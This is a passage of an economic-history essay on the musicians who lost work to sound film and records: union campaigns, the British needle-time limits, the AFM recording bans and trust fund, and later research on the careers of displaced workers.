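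The branch began its own campaign in the summer of 1936, when most cinemas had been without musicians for at least five years. Close to 5,000 people attended a meeting at the Manhattan Opera House and heard a proposal to boycott neighborhood theaters that employed no musicians. The branch picketed across the city and distributed 50,000 buttons and 10,000 placards. In a letter to the New York Times, it denied that it was fighting canned music and blamed the unemployment on owners who had got rid of orchestras and actors to increase their profits. Allegro reports that committees visited theater managers to ask for live music but achieved no concrete results.

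The picket lines thinned out over the winter. In 1937 Local 802 concentrated on RKO, which had 28 theaters in the city and had turned former vaudeville houses into cinemas. Members were briefly more enthusiastic than before. At the AFM's convention that year, the branch put forward 14 proposals to restrict mechanical music, including a ban on recording and direct action against the film studios, but the national union opposed them. Local 802 had already spent heavily on strike pay and relief, and its board ended the strike on July 8, 1937.

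By then the branch had no contracts to enforce or performances to withhold, so it depended entirely on audiences. They had kept going to the cinema in large numbers as the orchestras disappeared. Most people evidently liked sound films enough to do without live music, and many small cinemas had never offered much of it.

Pit musicians also could not make film scores scarce by striking. In one advertisement, the union complained that 300 musicians in Hollywood supplied the music for thousands of theaters. Those 300, who also belonged to the AFM, might have interrupted the supply, but they were doing very well. An officer of the Los Angeles branch predicted that talking pictures would be "a boon to musicians." Pessimists Archive's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music* quotes a 1929 newspaper report that local players were earning "concert artists' wages" for recording canned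 music. According to the same newsletter, the AFM limited these members to nine hours' work a week because it feared that rich musicians would lose interest in collective bargaining. The limit would also have spread the work among more people.

Weber had once believed in refusing to record, but by 1931 he called this an illusion. He thought the union would look ridiculous if it tried to decide what the public could see and hear, and that it could not have won. He was probably right that it could not have won in 1929, because the studios could have recruited replacements from thousands of unemployed players. But he had warned the companies in his 1930 letter of disputes at "all the theatres and picture studios everywhere," so he seems to have thought trouble in the studios was worth threatening.

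### The British cinemas

British musicians depended on cinemas even more heavily than American musicians did. According to sources cited in *Workers' Rights and Performing Rights* (Davison, 2012), cinemas provided at least 16,000 full-time jobs and 75 to 80 percent of paid work in music in Britain by 1928. In the United States, only about a third of the AFM's full-time musicians worked in theaters. British cinema owners also had a strong reason to cut their bands. At one Glasgow cinema in September 1926, musicians cost £97 a week, almost a quarter of all running costs.

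In the mid-1920s the Musicians' Union was occupied with other disputes, demanding a weekly day off, restrictions on foreign players, and an end to free public concerts by police and military bands. One of its settlements resembled American standby pay. When a Black American band came to a London theater in 1926, the union and the Ministry of Labour arranged for the theater to employ the same number of British musicians, who did not have to play. Employers ignored the ruling against the seven-day week, saying that business had fallen after the General Strike of 1926. They were confident that enough musicians would defy the union and work in the cinemas. Izod found that they were right, because many players with families to support accepted whatever hours and wages they could get.

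In January 1928 the union nevertheless announced the largest membership in its history and wage increases in several cities. That September *Tinned Music*, a report from London by the Australian and N.Z. Press Association, predicted that sound films would put two-thirds of Britain's cinema musicians out of work within two years. The union tried both to resist the new equipment and to soften its effects on members. The owners' association was eager to dismiss orchestras as soon as was practical, as its trade paper shows, according to *When Squawkies Became Talkies* (Izod, 2020). The Variety Artists' Federation, which represented stage performers, called for the kind of boycott that Weber had rejected, appealing to the public to stay away from cinemas that had replaced their musicians and artists with "canned entertainment."

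The union's Glasgow branch recorded how quickly cinema musicians in Scotland lost their jobs. In September 1929, 14 Scottish cinemas had sound equipment and 70 musicians were unemployed. A year later, only 27 cinemas still had no sound equipment, and between 480 and 500 musicians were out of work. By January 1931, the last two dozen cinema musicians were playing in no more than ten cinemas, all in rural Scotland and the Borders.

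Pay fell as well, because with so many experienced players looking for work, the more ruthless cinema and theater managers could cut the wages of those they kept. The AFM had prevented or at least delayed this in the big American chains by threatening a national strike. The British union was in a poor position to do the same, since its members had already broken ranks over the day off. It was also losing subscriptions so quickly that it had to dismiss some of its organizers. Its membership fell from 19,753 in 1924 to 6,772 in 1934.

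On June 22, 1931, the employment exchanges had 4,478 people registered as wholly unemployed and looking for work as musicians (Hansard, 1931). That equals about 28 percent of the 16,000 cinema jobs, but the exchanges did not count people who had changed trades, found part-time work or never registered, and they also counted musicians who had lost jobs outside the cinema. Another member of parliament asked for a figure from before sound film for comparison. Bondfield promised to look into it but doubted that she could provide one.

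Many unemployed musicians looked for private pupils, just as the loss of jobs was making a career in music less attractive to students. Ethel Snowden, whose husband was chancellor of the exchequer, asked in a speech whether unemployed musicians might do better as "butchers, bakers, or candle-stick-makers." The union resented the remark, though some of its members must have been wondering the same thing.

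### Needle time

The union later regained bargaining power in radio. In 1933 a court ruled against a café in Bristol that had played the Gramophone Company's records to its customers without permission. The following year the record companies set up Phonographic Performance Limited (PPL) to license the public use of their records. PPL used the conditions of its licenses to limit how many hours of records the BBC could broadcast each week. This allowance became known as needle time. *Negotiating needletime* (Cloonan, 2016) traces its history through the BBC's archives.

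At first the limits mainly served the record companies, which feared that people would not buy records they could hear on the radio. The Musicians' Union took little interest because few of its members made records. As the BBC played more of them, the union came to see them as a threat to live work. In 1946 it reached an agreement with PPL that had three parts:

- PPL would progressively reduce the BBC's hours.
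- It would put conditions on licenses for public performance, so that records did not displace musicians.
- It would pay the union 12.5 percent of its net income on behalf of session players, the mostly unnamed musicians who accompanied the main artists.

Nobody had kept proper records of which session players performed on which recordings, so the union spent the money on promoting live music. PPL did not allow the union to spend it on strikes against PPL's members.

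The union did not sign the contracts between PPL and the BBC, but both sides needed its members. The BBC filled much of its airtime with live music. The record companies feared a recording strike like the AFM's, and British officials knew that the two unions had close links. Cinema owners had been in a much stronger position because they no longer needed British musicians once they could rent films with recorded scores.

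| Period | Hours of records a week on the BBC's main stations | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1935–37 | 14 per station | £20,000 |
| From 1941 | 21 per station | £40,000 |
| 1947–50 | 30, then 26, then 22 in total | £65,000 |
| From 1964 | 75 in total | £335,500 |
| From 1968 | 82 in total | £400,062 |
| 1984–85 | 162 in total | £5 million |

From the 1960s the union increasingly let the BBC broadcast more hours of records in exchange for jobs. In 1964 it accepted 47 more hours a week, and in return the BBC agreed to create a training orchestra for about 65 young players, which lasted from 1966 to 1977. Later agreements committed the BBC to spending guaranteed amounts on live musicians. In 1980 the BBC planned to close five of its 11 orchestras, and its musicians went on strike. PPL told the BBC that it could not fill the gaps with extra records. The BBC kept three of the five orchestras.

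These arrangements preserved orchestral posts and a good deal of session work, especially in London. Cloonan could not say how many jobs they saved, and he notes that people widely accepted the union's argument about unemployment although little research supported it. The arrangements had drawbacks for listeners. When the BBC opened its pop station, Radio 1, in 1967, it had too little needle time to play hits all day, so its disc jockeys talked to fill the gaps and its dance bands performed cover versions. The shortage also led the BBC to record its own sessions with pop musicians, which even some opponents of the system came to value.

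The 1946 needle time agreement came some 15 years too late to help the cinema musicians who had lost their jobs around 1930, and the BBC and the union were mainly concerned with classical players.

In 1988 the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, which investigated unfair competition, ruled that the limits were anti-competitive. In December the government agreed that PPL should abandon them, along with its rule that larger discotheques had to employ musicians (Hansard, 1988). Broadcasters still had to pay for the records they played, but they could now play as many as they liked.

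## The recording bans of the 1940s and the funds they won

The strike that British record companies feared had begun in the United States on August 1, 1942, when members of the AFM stopped making records. The union had failed to keep musicians in the cinemas, and now wanted the companies that sold recorded music to pay for live performances elsewhere. It won these payments after 27 months, but had to win them again in 1948 because Congress had made the first arrangement illegal.

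### Why the union stopped recording

The AFM first tried to control what people did with records after buying them. Broadcasting's *AFM Winding Up Radio-Music Accord* (1938) reports that union officers met with the three largest record makers and presented a new license form. The union meant these licenses to keep records out of commercial use, according to Leiter's *The Musicians and Petrillo* (1953). In 1940, however, the courts ruled such limits unenforceable.

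Copyright law didn't help the players either. The 1909 Copyright Act gave composers rights in recordings of their music but gave players none, as the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022) notes in its history of the dispute. The AFM never campaigned very hard for a performers' copyright, because the money would have gone to the musicians who made records. They were already well paid, and the union wanted to help members who were out of work.

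James Caesar Petrillo, the head of the Chicago branch, became president of the AFM in 1940. His real target was radio, where music filled nearly three quarters of the airtime and more than half of that music was recorded. Radio stations bought only 1 percent of all records, while 19 percent went to juke boxes and 80 percent to people's homes. Petrillo said he did not mind people playing records at home, but families and radio stations could buy the same discs, so he could not cut off the stations without cutting off everyone.

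### The ban of 1942–44

The ban applied to all AFM members, including symphony orchestras, even though the union admitted that orchestral records displaced nobody. Members could still play on live radio and make recordings for the government's war effort. For the first month they could also record radio programs for a station to play once and then destroy. Petrillo ended this exemption when his lawyers warned that it might be illegal to favor one kind of recording over another.

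The record companies used their several weeks' notice to stockpile new recordings, and they also reissued old ones. In 1943 Columbia reissued a 1939 recording by Harry James's band that had originally sold about 5,000 copies. The reissue gave top billing to the singer, Frank Sinatra, and spent 18 weeks on the best-seller list. Singers did not belong to the AFM, so companies also recorded them with vocal groups in place of bands, until Petrillo warned the leading singers that the union would remember it. A few musicians recorded under false names such as Peter Piper. Some records came in from Mexico and Cuba, but the British Musicians' Union helped the AFM by blocking exports from Britain.

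At first the companies had little reason to settle. Records contained shellac from India, which the war had made scarce, and government quotas limited production with or without the ban. The Music Performance Trust Fund describes the industry as being in free fall by the summer of 1943, but Leiter thought the shortage made the ban fairly easy to bear. The timing of the settlements fits Leiter's account better, since two of the biggest companies held out until there was more shellac.

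The public was mostly against the union. In a 1942 Gallup poll, 73 percent of respondents wanted the government to take legal action to stop Petrillo, and 12 percent opposed it. The Justice Department had already asked for an injunction under the antitrust laws, but the courts refused to grant one because they accepted the union's argument that the case involved a labor dispute. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in February 1943.

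That month the AFM proposed that the companies pay a fee on every record into a fund to reduce unemployment among musicians. The companies refused to support musicians they had never employed. The case eventually reached the National War Labor Board, which handled wartime labor disputes. The union told the board that this was not a labor dispute, although it had told the courts that it was. In June 1944 the board ordered the musicians back to work and told the two sides to negotiate over payments to a fund. The union refused to send them back until the remaining companies had signed.

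In a telegram on October 4, President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to obey the order. Petrillo had once promised to end the ban if Roosevelt asked, but he refused because most companies had signed by then and he would not give the others better terms. Seizing the industry was the only threat Roosevelt could make against the union, and he ruled it out in the same telegram because the ban was not seriously hindering the war.

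Competition between the companies was more effective. Decca, which made half of all American records according to Time, signed in September 1943, and Capitol followed in October. By the summer of 1944 the main holdouts were RCA Victor and Columbia. Their owners also controlled the NBC and CBS radio networks and feared that the union would demand royalties there too. But Decca was recording almost all the new songs, which tempted RCA Victor's and Columbia's artists to join it, and the violinist Jascha Heifetz gave up his exclusive contract with RCA Victor. Both companies signed in November 1944. RCA Victor was recording again the next afternoon, according to the Motion Picture Herald (1944).

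Weber had dismissed a recording ban as an illusion. It worked for Petrillo partly because the AFM could punish anyone who broke it. Professional musicians earned most of their income in places that hired only union members, so a player the union expelled would lose far more than recording fees. The record companies also needed well-known bands and soloists, whom unemployed players could not replace.

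### A quarter of a cent per record

About 600 companies eventually accepted the agreement. They paid the union a quarter of a cent for each 35-cent record, rising to five cents for a $2 record, and 2.5 percent of the price of more expensive records. Companies that rented recordings to radio stations paid 3 percent of the rental income.

Suppose a 35-cent record sold a million copies. Buyers would have spent $350,000, of which the fund would have received $2,500. Union scale for a three-hour recording session was about $30 before October 1946, so a 15-member band might have earned $450 in total for making the record. The fund would have collected more than five times as much. But on sales of 10,000 copies, it would have received only $25, less than one player's session fee.

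The union controlled the fund and could inspect the companies' books. Most contracts required it to spend the money on employing live musicians and limited administrative costs to 5 percent. Under a plan that took effect in February 1947, each branch could spend $10.43 per member, except that the three largest got only $2 for each member beyond the first 5,000. One of these with 30,000 members could therefore spend about $102,000, or $3.40 per member.

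The branches hired their own members to play at free events in veterans' hospitals, schools and other institutions. Teenage dances were the most common events and symphony concerts the least common. The national union had to approve every program, but the formula was not based on how much work a branch had lost to recordings. Some members complained that branch officers gave the jobs to their favorites rather than to the unemployed. Leiter thought many of these critics were simply disgruntled.

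The companies paid in more than $4.5 million, and the union spent almost all of it between 1947 and 1950. The money paid for nearly 19,000 performances and more than 450,000 jobs, at an average of about $10 per job. At that rate, the $2,500 from the million-selling record would have paid 250 musicians for one job each.

The union still had no control over radio stations or juke boxes. The stations and juke box operators paid nothing toward the fund, even indirectly, because record prices did not go up.

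### The Lea Act and the Taft-Hartley Act

The AFM also pressured radio stations directly. It told them how many staff musicians to employ and demanded standby fees when amateurs played on the air. In July 1942 it forced NBC to cancel a series of concerts by the school orchestra of a summer music camp at Interlochen, Michigan. According to the camp, NBC filled the time with its studio orchestra and hired no extra musicians. The cancellation angered several members of Congress and created little or no work for union musicians.

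Congress responded in April 1946 with the Lea Act, also known as the Anti-Petrillo Act. The act made it illegal to force broadcasters to hire more people than they needed, pay for work that nobody had done, pay a charge for using records, or keep noncommercial educational programs off the air. Offenders risked a year in prison and a $1,000 fine.

Petrillo tested the law by calling a strike at WAAF, a Chicago station that employed three musicians and had refused to hire three more. A district judge ruled the law unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling five to three in June 1947. The judge then acquitted Petrillo, finding that the government had not proved coercion. Even so, the AFM stopped collecting standby fees from radio, and stations gradually employed fewer staff musicians. In 1949 only 501 of more than 2,100 licensed AM stations employed musicians throughout the year.

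The Lea Act apparently did not affect the recording fund, but the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 did. It allowed employers to pay into a welfare fund only if they had an equal say in running it and the money went to their own employees or the employees' families. The AFM ran its fund alone and spent the money on people most of whom had never worked for a record company.

### The second ban and the independent trustee

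The recording contracts expired at the end of 1947, and the AFM stopped recording again on January 1, 1948. Petrillo had earlier challenged Congress to "make a law to make us go to work."

The large record companies were much better prepared this time. They had stockpiled so many recordings that they would have lost money if the ban had ended immediately, and they lacked only the newest hits. The Music Performance Trust Fund says the companies caused the strike by refusing to look for a legal way to continue the royalties. In Leiter's less one-sided account, the companies told Congress in January 1948 that they were willing to keep paying but that Taft-Hartley prevented it, and Petrillo did not agree to negotiate a general solution until September.

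On December 14, 1948, the union and the record companies signed an agreement that solved the legal problem by making the public the official beneficiary of a new fund, the Music Performance Trust Fund. The companies would pay royalties to a trustee, who would spend the money on free concerts and could hire musicians whether or not they belonged to the union. Since this was not a welfare fund for employees, the rule about whose employees could benefit did not seem to apply. The Attorney General and the Labor Department's chief lawyer approved the plan because the union would not appoint the trustee.

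The companies chose Samuel Rosenbaum, a Philadelphia lawyer and banker who had once run a radio station. His wife was the principal harpist of the Philadelphia Orchestra and a union member. Wolf's *Who Paid for All those Free Concerts* describes how Rosenbaum traveled the country persuading towns and businesses to share the cost of concerts. He was independent of the union and the record companies but not always careful about conflicts of interest. The fund paid for many concerts by an organization his wife headed.

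The new royalty was 1 percent of the retail price for records under a dollar, rising to 2.5 percent for those over $2. A million 35-cent records would now bring in $3,500 instead of $2,500.

### Whose money was it?

The fund grew along with the record business. Its yearly allocations rose from $900,000 in 1950 to $2.8 million in 1956 and about $6.2 million for the year ending in June 1959, according to Variety (1958). In 1955 it paid for more than 23,000 performances and 179,000 jobs, as Variety's *Music Trust Fund Allocations Soaring* (1956) reported.

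The average payment per job was $11.60. Reader's Digest, which divided $2.08 million by "179,000 beneficiaries", reported this as the average per person, and Burlingame (1997) repeats the error in *For the Record*. Some musicians must have had several jobs, so fewer than 179,000 people shared the money and the average per person was higher. Still, a musician would have needed more than five of these jobs a week to earn the $60 that a typical cinema player had earned in 1929, even before allowing for inflation.

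Many AFM members did not depend on music for their income. Leiter cites a 1947 estimate that 32,400 of the union's 216,000 members made their whole living from it. About twice as many combined it with other work, and more than 86,000 had stopped playing.

Musicians who recorded for films, television and records in Los Angeles increasingly felt the fund was giving away their wages. In 1954 the AFM negotiated a 10 percent raise for record sessions, the first in eight years, and had the record companies pay it into the fund. In June 1955 the union also diverted to the fund the $25 that musicians received when a studio sold television a film they had played on. AFM officials said members contributed nothing, since the record and television companies paid the royalties. The Los Angeles branch called this a technicality, because the record companies had agreed to pay more into the fund instead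 of raising wages.

The musicians were right that the raise and the film payments were their wages, since the companies would have had to pay that money anyway and the union chose who received it. The original royalty is harder to describe that way, because the companies agreed to it only after the whole union stopped recording.

The fund also led to less work for musicians. From 1951 the AFM demanded 5 percent from the producers of filmed television shows. Leiter describes this as a share of the income from leasing the films, while musicians Burlingame interviewed remembered it as a share of the budget, due before a producer could hire anyone. Many producers avoided the charge by using music recorded abroad, and by 1955 four-fifths of filmed television shows used such music. Burlingame wrote his book for an association of recording musicians and clearly sympathizes with them, but the fund's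 accounts support him on this point. Its income from television films fell from a peak of about $700,000 in 1953 to $168,600 in 1956 and $39,100 in 1957.

Lawsuits may explain part of the later decline. Royalties on records kept rising, probably because the rate was lower and buyers wanted particular performers. A television producer who needed background music could use almost any competent orchestra.

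### The Los Angeles revolt

In January 1956 Cecil Read, a trumpeter and the vice president of the Los Angeles branch, took the musicians' complaints to the AFM's national board, without success. On February 27 members suspended the branch's president, who had sided with Petrillo, at a large meeting and made Read acting president, according to Broadcasting Telecasting. The union brought in the labor lawyer Arthur Goldberg as referee. Variety's *Labor Referee Recommends Expulsion Of Read, Anti-Petrillo Coast Leader* (1956) reported that Goldberg had found Read and ten others guilty of an illegal conspiracy. The union's convention upheld the expulsions in June.

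Read called the fund Petrillo's "personal political slush fund." Small branches could outvote Los Angeles, New York and Chicago at conventions, and the original formula had given them more money per member than those three. Whatever Petrillo's motives, this made the fund popular with the delegates who kept him in office. But Rosenbaum had been in charge of the money since 1948, so Petrillo could not hand it out as he liked.

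Musicians also filed four lawsuits against the union, claiming more than $15 million. In *Atkinson v. Superior Court* (1957), the California Supreme Court ruled that the state's courts could decide who should receive the payments, even though the trustee was in New York. The court did not decide whether the money was wages. The musicians eventually settled for about $3.5 million.

In February 1958 the AFM called a strike at the major film studios, and about 300 staff musicians walked out. In March the rebels, who now could not work, founded a rival union, the Musicians Guild of America. In July the studios' musicians voted 580 to 484 to have the Guild represent them. The Guild dropped the 5 percent television charge, and in return the studios promised at least one recording session for every 13 episodes of a television series. The Guild also accepted the end of the studios' permanent orchestras,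 so some musicians lost steady jobs while others gained freelance work.

Petrillo had announced his retirement in May. His successor, Herman Kenin, adopted much of what the Guild wanted. He abolished the television charge, directed raises back to the musicians who had earned them, and set up a pension plan for freelancers. In September 1960 the AFM won back the right to represent the studio musicians by 473 votes to 408.

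A year later Kenin offered the Guild terms for reuniting. The AFM would try to arrange for half of the record royalties to go to the musicians who had played on the records. All musicians could vote on their own contracts, and the expelled members could return without penalty. The Guild accepted and dissolved.

### The case for sharing the money

The AFM justified the fund by contrasting musicians with coal miners. People burn coal once and then need more, but they can play a record repeatedly in place of a band. The union argued that musicians who made records had therefore been well paid for helping to put other musicians out of work. Petrillo told the 1956 convention that while the Los Angeles players were making their money, the union had established a new principle of giving money to those without work.

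The recording musicians also could not have won the royalty alone. The bans held partly because the union could bar anyone who broke them from live engagements, so members who never made records played an important part in winning the royalty, and it was reasonable to share the proceeds with them.

The way the union shared the funds is harder to defend. When the first concerts took place in 1947, most of the cinema musicians had been out of those jobs for more than 15 years. Nobody tried to find them or to measure what other musicians had lost. In its account of Petrillo's Senate testimony, the National Association of Broadcasters, which opposed the ban, had noted that he could not name any musicians displaced by radio or say how many of his members mainly did other work (NAB 1943). Leiter supported the principle of a fund but worried that people would join the union because it provided work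 for unemployed members. The AFM admitted nearly anyone who claimed to be a musician, so the number of unemployed musicians might never fall.

The fund was therefore a sensible way to pay for live music in places that had little of it, but a poor way to compensate displaced musicians. Musicians still disagree about Petrillo. A lawyer for the New York branch wrote that musicians throughout the country owed him a "huge debt," and Berliner (2016) replied in *Another Take on James Petrillo* that Petrillo had been the enemy of those who made recordings.

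### What remains of the funds

The division agreed in 1961 has lasted. The Sound Recording Special Payments Fund pays musicians who play on records, and the Music Performance Trust Fund pays for free concerts. The trust fund's main contributors are Sony, Universal and Warner, and it supports thousands of events a year in the United States and Canada, according to its *Our Mission*.

In 2004 the fund supported 11,000 performances and paid $10 million in musicians' wages, according to AFM Local 655's *A Brief History of the Music Performance Fund*. Its income then fell as people downloaded music instead of buying discs, until its survival was in doubt. Wolf reports that a new agreement covering streaming has since raised its budget to five times its lowest level.

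The rules for a concert have changed little since Rosenbaum's time. AFM Local 655's *Member Benefits* (2025) requires free admission, a co-sponsor who pays part of the cost, and wages at the local union scale. The fund acts as the musicians' employer and contributes to their pensions. Nobody may record or film the performance.

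## What later studies found about careers after displacement

The recording funds paid musicians, but nobody found out what those musicians had lost. The Bureau of Labor Statistics followed the dismissed players in Washington for only about a year, which was long enough to see who found work quickly but too short to see whether people ever got back to their old pay, or what happened to the teenagers who would have taken the same jobs a few years later. Economists have since measured longer-term effects for screen actors, live entertainers and telephone operators, and for Americans whose occupations have shrunk since 2000.

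### More film actors, with shorter careers

Film historians have long believed that sound ended the careers of some silent stars. Famous cases prove little, because actors' careers often end abruptly. Hanssen (2020), in *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, therefore checked whether career endings became more common when sound arrived, and found that they did for both stars and minor actors.

Hanssen's data cover nearly 10,000 actors who appeared in films between 1920 and 1940. He compared the hazard rate, the chance that a working actor would drop out of films in a given period, across the silent era, a transition lasting several years, and the sound era. In a conference version of the paper, he put the rate 30 to 50 percent lower in the silent era than during the transition, but only 10 percent lower in the sound era. Film acting therefore remained a riskier career after the studios converted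 to sound than it had been in the silent era.

Yet the number of actors in feature films rose substantially, partly because sound increased demand. If actors were also dropping out faster, far more newcomers must have been arriving. Much of the work that sound film created therefore went to people who had not been in silent films.

Film credits do not show what actors earned or whether those who disappeared from the credits went back to the stage. Sound also reached the whole American film industry within a few years, so there was no silent branch left for comparison. The Depression could have ended some of these careers, but it should also have reduced the number of actors, which instead grew.

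### Local television and the pay of entertainers

Television is easier to study because it reached some cities years before others. Early stations had no good way to record a show or relay it to another city, so most produced their own programs live, close to their antennas. Before television, a live show reached 1,165 people on average, while the median television station could reach about 75,000 households.

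Koenig (2020), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, used the spread of these stations to test an economic theory about stars. According to the theory, many performers can make a decent living when a performance reaches only one room, because the best performers cannot be everywhere. When a technology carries one show to a whole region, audiences shift toward the best performers, whose pay rises steeply. The price of an ordinary performance falls, and ordinary performers lose income or work.

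Koenig took wages from the censuses of 1940 to 1970 for actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labor markets. He then compared places that gained a station with places that had none, over the same years. After a launch, wages at the 99th percentile of local entertainers rose by about 15 percent. The top 1 percent's share of all local entertainers' income rose by 57 percent. He also looked at where entertainers stood among all American earners:

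| Position in the US wage distribution | Change in the share of entertainers there after a station launch |
|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | Roughly doubled |
| 95th to 99th percentile | Rose, by about a tenth as much as the top group |
| 90th to 95th percentile | No gain |
| 75th to 90th percentile | Fell by about half |
| 50th to 75th percentile | Similar fall |
| 25th to 50th percentile | Little change |
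| Bottom quarter | Modest rise |

Television stations might have opened in places where entertainment was already booming, which could also explain the rise in top pay. A halt in licensing made it possible to check. In 1948 the Federal Communications Commission, which licensed stations, stopped approving new ones because its model of how far signals traveled was wrong. Cities that were next in line had to wait at least four years, and top pay for entertainers there did not jump when their stations had been due to open. In cities that did get stations, the gains faded after 1956, when videotape allowed filming to move to Los Angeles and New York.

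To measure television's effect on jobs, Koenig compared places where people could watch it with places where they couldn't, regardless of whether a station filmed locally. About 13 percent of entertainers' jobs disappeared where people could watch television. Records from more than 4,000 county fairs suggest this happened because live shows lost money to television. Spending on grandstand shows fell, while spending on candy and rides held up. Overall spending at the fairs fell by only about 5 percent, and that estimate is imprecise.

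Koenig found 59 leading television performers of 1949 in the 1940 census, and most had already been near the top of the trade. Competition between employers also affected top pay, which barely rose in places with a single station.

He followed only those 59 people individually. The censuses show that an area had fewer middle-income entertainers, but not whether the missing ones took worse engagements, changed trades or retired. Because he combined musicians with actors, athletes and others, the loss among musicians alone may have been higher or lower than 13 percent.

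His 2020 draft also seems to overstate how much of modern stars' income the theory explains. Koenig estimated that a 1 percent larger audience raises top pay by 0.17 percent. Audiences for the biggest shows grew about 200-fold between 1939 and 2010, and he concluded that this raised top pay 34-fold, about two-thirds of the actual 50-fold rise. He appears to have multiplied 200 by 0.17. But percentage changes compound, so the correct calculation is 200 to the power of 0.17, which gives only about a 2.5-fold rise. The error does not affect his measurements of what happened when stations opened, and the published version, Koenig (2023), reports the same pattern of gains at the very top and losses below.

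Koenig does not expect this pattern everywhere. He explained in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023) that it occurs only where audiences don't see two mediocre performers as a substitute for one good one.

### What happened to workers who already had the job

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, followed ordinary telephone operators, who connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In the late 1910s AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, began to install dial telephones and machinery that connected local calls without an operator. A town of under 100,000 people usually switched all at once, but neighboring towns could switch years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, switched in March 1939.

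Researchers usually trace people from one census to the next by name, age and birthplace, but this fails when a woman marries and changes her name. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used family trees that genealogists and descendants had built on the website FamilySearch. They traced 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They compared operators in towns that switched with those in towns that did not, and with other working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighborhood.

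Ten years later, women who had been telephone operators in towns that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than their counterparts elsewhere. In towns that had not switched, operators were more likely than their neighbors to be working as operators ten years later, and the 8-point drop was about a third of that difference. The effect looks small partly because most operators were young and left quickly anyway. AT&T reported turnover of up to 40 percent a year in internal memos.

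Women over 25, who were more likely to have made a career of the work, fared worse. They were about 12 to 14 points less likely to be operators a decade later, and about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women of all ages who still worked, those from the towns that switched were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Typical pay in their occupations was about 5 percent lower than in those of former operators elsewhere. Few had found other jobs in the telephone industry or at a private company's switchboard.

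A survey soon after displacement could not have shown all this. The Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor interviewed 78 displaced operators in two cities and reported in 1933 that 51 had jobs a year later, including 18 back with the telephone company. The share was similar among the Washington musicians. Of the 73 who stayed in the city and could be found, 51 had some work, though some worked only part-time.

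The linked sample has its own gaps. Feigenbaum and Gross traced fewer than one in five of the operators they looked for. They gave more weight to the kinds of women whom family trees tend to miss, but a woman with no descendants is less likely to appear in one, and she may also have been more likely to depend on the job for life. A census taken every ten years misses spells of unemployment in between. The pay comparison uses each occupation's median earnings in 1940, so it misses pay cuts among women who stayed in the same occupation.

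Actual earnings are available for more recent workers. Barth, Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States*, linked the 2000 census to earnings records through 2020 for more than 2.4 million people. Those who started in an occupation that later shrank by at least a quarter earned about 5 percent less in total over the period, or roughly one year's pay. They worked slightly more quarters than other people, so the shortfall came from lower pay while working, not from time without a job.

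*Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in Norway* (Barth, Hoen and colleagues, 2026) reports an earnings loss similar to the American one, but a different result for employment. From 2007 to 2024, people in declining occupations lost 4.7 percent of cumulative earnings and worked 0.4 fewer years, although other differences between the workers explained most of the gap in employment. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* reports an earnings loss in Sweden that is also close to the American one, based on comparing people who worked in different occupations in 1985 but had the same sex, age, education, income and location.

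These averages probably understate what a cinema musician lost. When an occupation shrinks by a quarter over 20 years, employers can make much of the reduction by not replacing people who retire, whereas Washington's straight picture houses cut nine in ten of their musicians almost at once. The studies of declining occupations also do not isolate the effect of technology. Imports and changing tastes shrink occupations too, and workers in declining occupations may differ from other workers in ways the records do not show.

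Researchers could in principle use linked censuses to find where cinema musicians were in 1940, but the comparison would be harder than for operators. No American city had kept its silent cinemas by then, so none could serve as a comparison the way Lowell did for operators. Hotel musicians would be a poor comparison group because former cinema players had taken some of the hotel jobs. Neighbors in other trades would be a better one, though the Depression hit some trades much harder than others.

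### The young women who would have been operators

Telephone operating was one of the most common first jobs for young American women. After a town switched to dial, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent. The job had made up only about 2 percent of young women's employment at any one time, but because turnover was high, it might have been the first job of as many as 10 to 15 percent of the women in some age groups.

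Feigenbaum and Gross compared towns before and after the switch to see whether later groups of young women were less likely to work. They found no decline. The estimated share of young women with jobs changed by only 0.03 of a percentage point in towns that switched.

This estimate is less conclusive than it sounds. Its standard error is 0.43 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall in employment of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. The switch removed operator jobs for about 0.66 percent of all young women in these towns, so the interval does not quite exclude the possibility that every lost operator job left one more young woman without work.

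However, that is unlikely because other jobs grew. Among young women who worked, the share employed as operators fell by about 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists, stenographers and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8. Together, these gains offset most of the loss. Women aged 21 to 25 often moved into office work at similar pay, while those under 21 were more likely to wait tables for lower pay.

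The reason other employers wanted them is harder to establish. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Cheaper telephone calls were not the reason, since telephone companies usually raised their rates after the change. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in wages, but their data could not rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

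The recovery did not happen everywhere. In the cities that the Depression initially hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the switch. Cities that relied on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also adjusted less well. The findings concern white, American-born women, because AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.

The study's measure of employment is also less suited to would-be musicians. It counts a young woman as no worse off in employment if she becomes a secretary instead of an operator, which is reasonable when both jobs require a good education and a few weeks or months of training. Someone who has practiced the violin since childhood and becomes a secretary also has a job, but loses most of the use of that practice.

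Displaced workers may not pass their losses on to their children. In American data for 2000 to 2020, Barth and colleagues found that workers' later occupations depended much more on where those workers had started than their children's occupations did.

### Incumbents, entrants and stars

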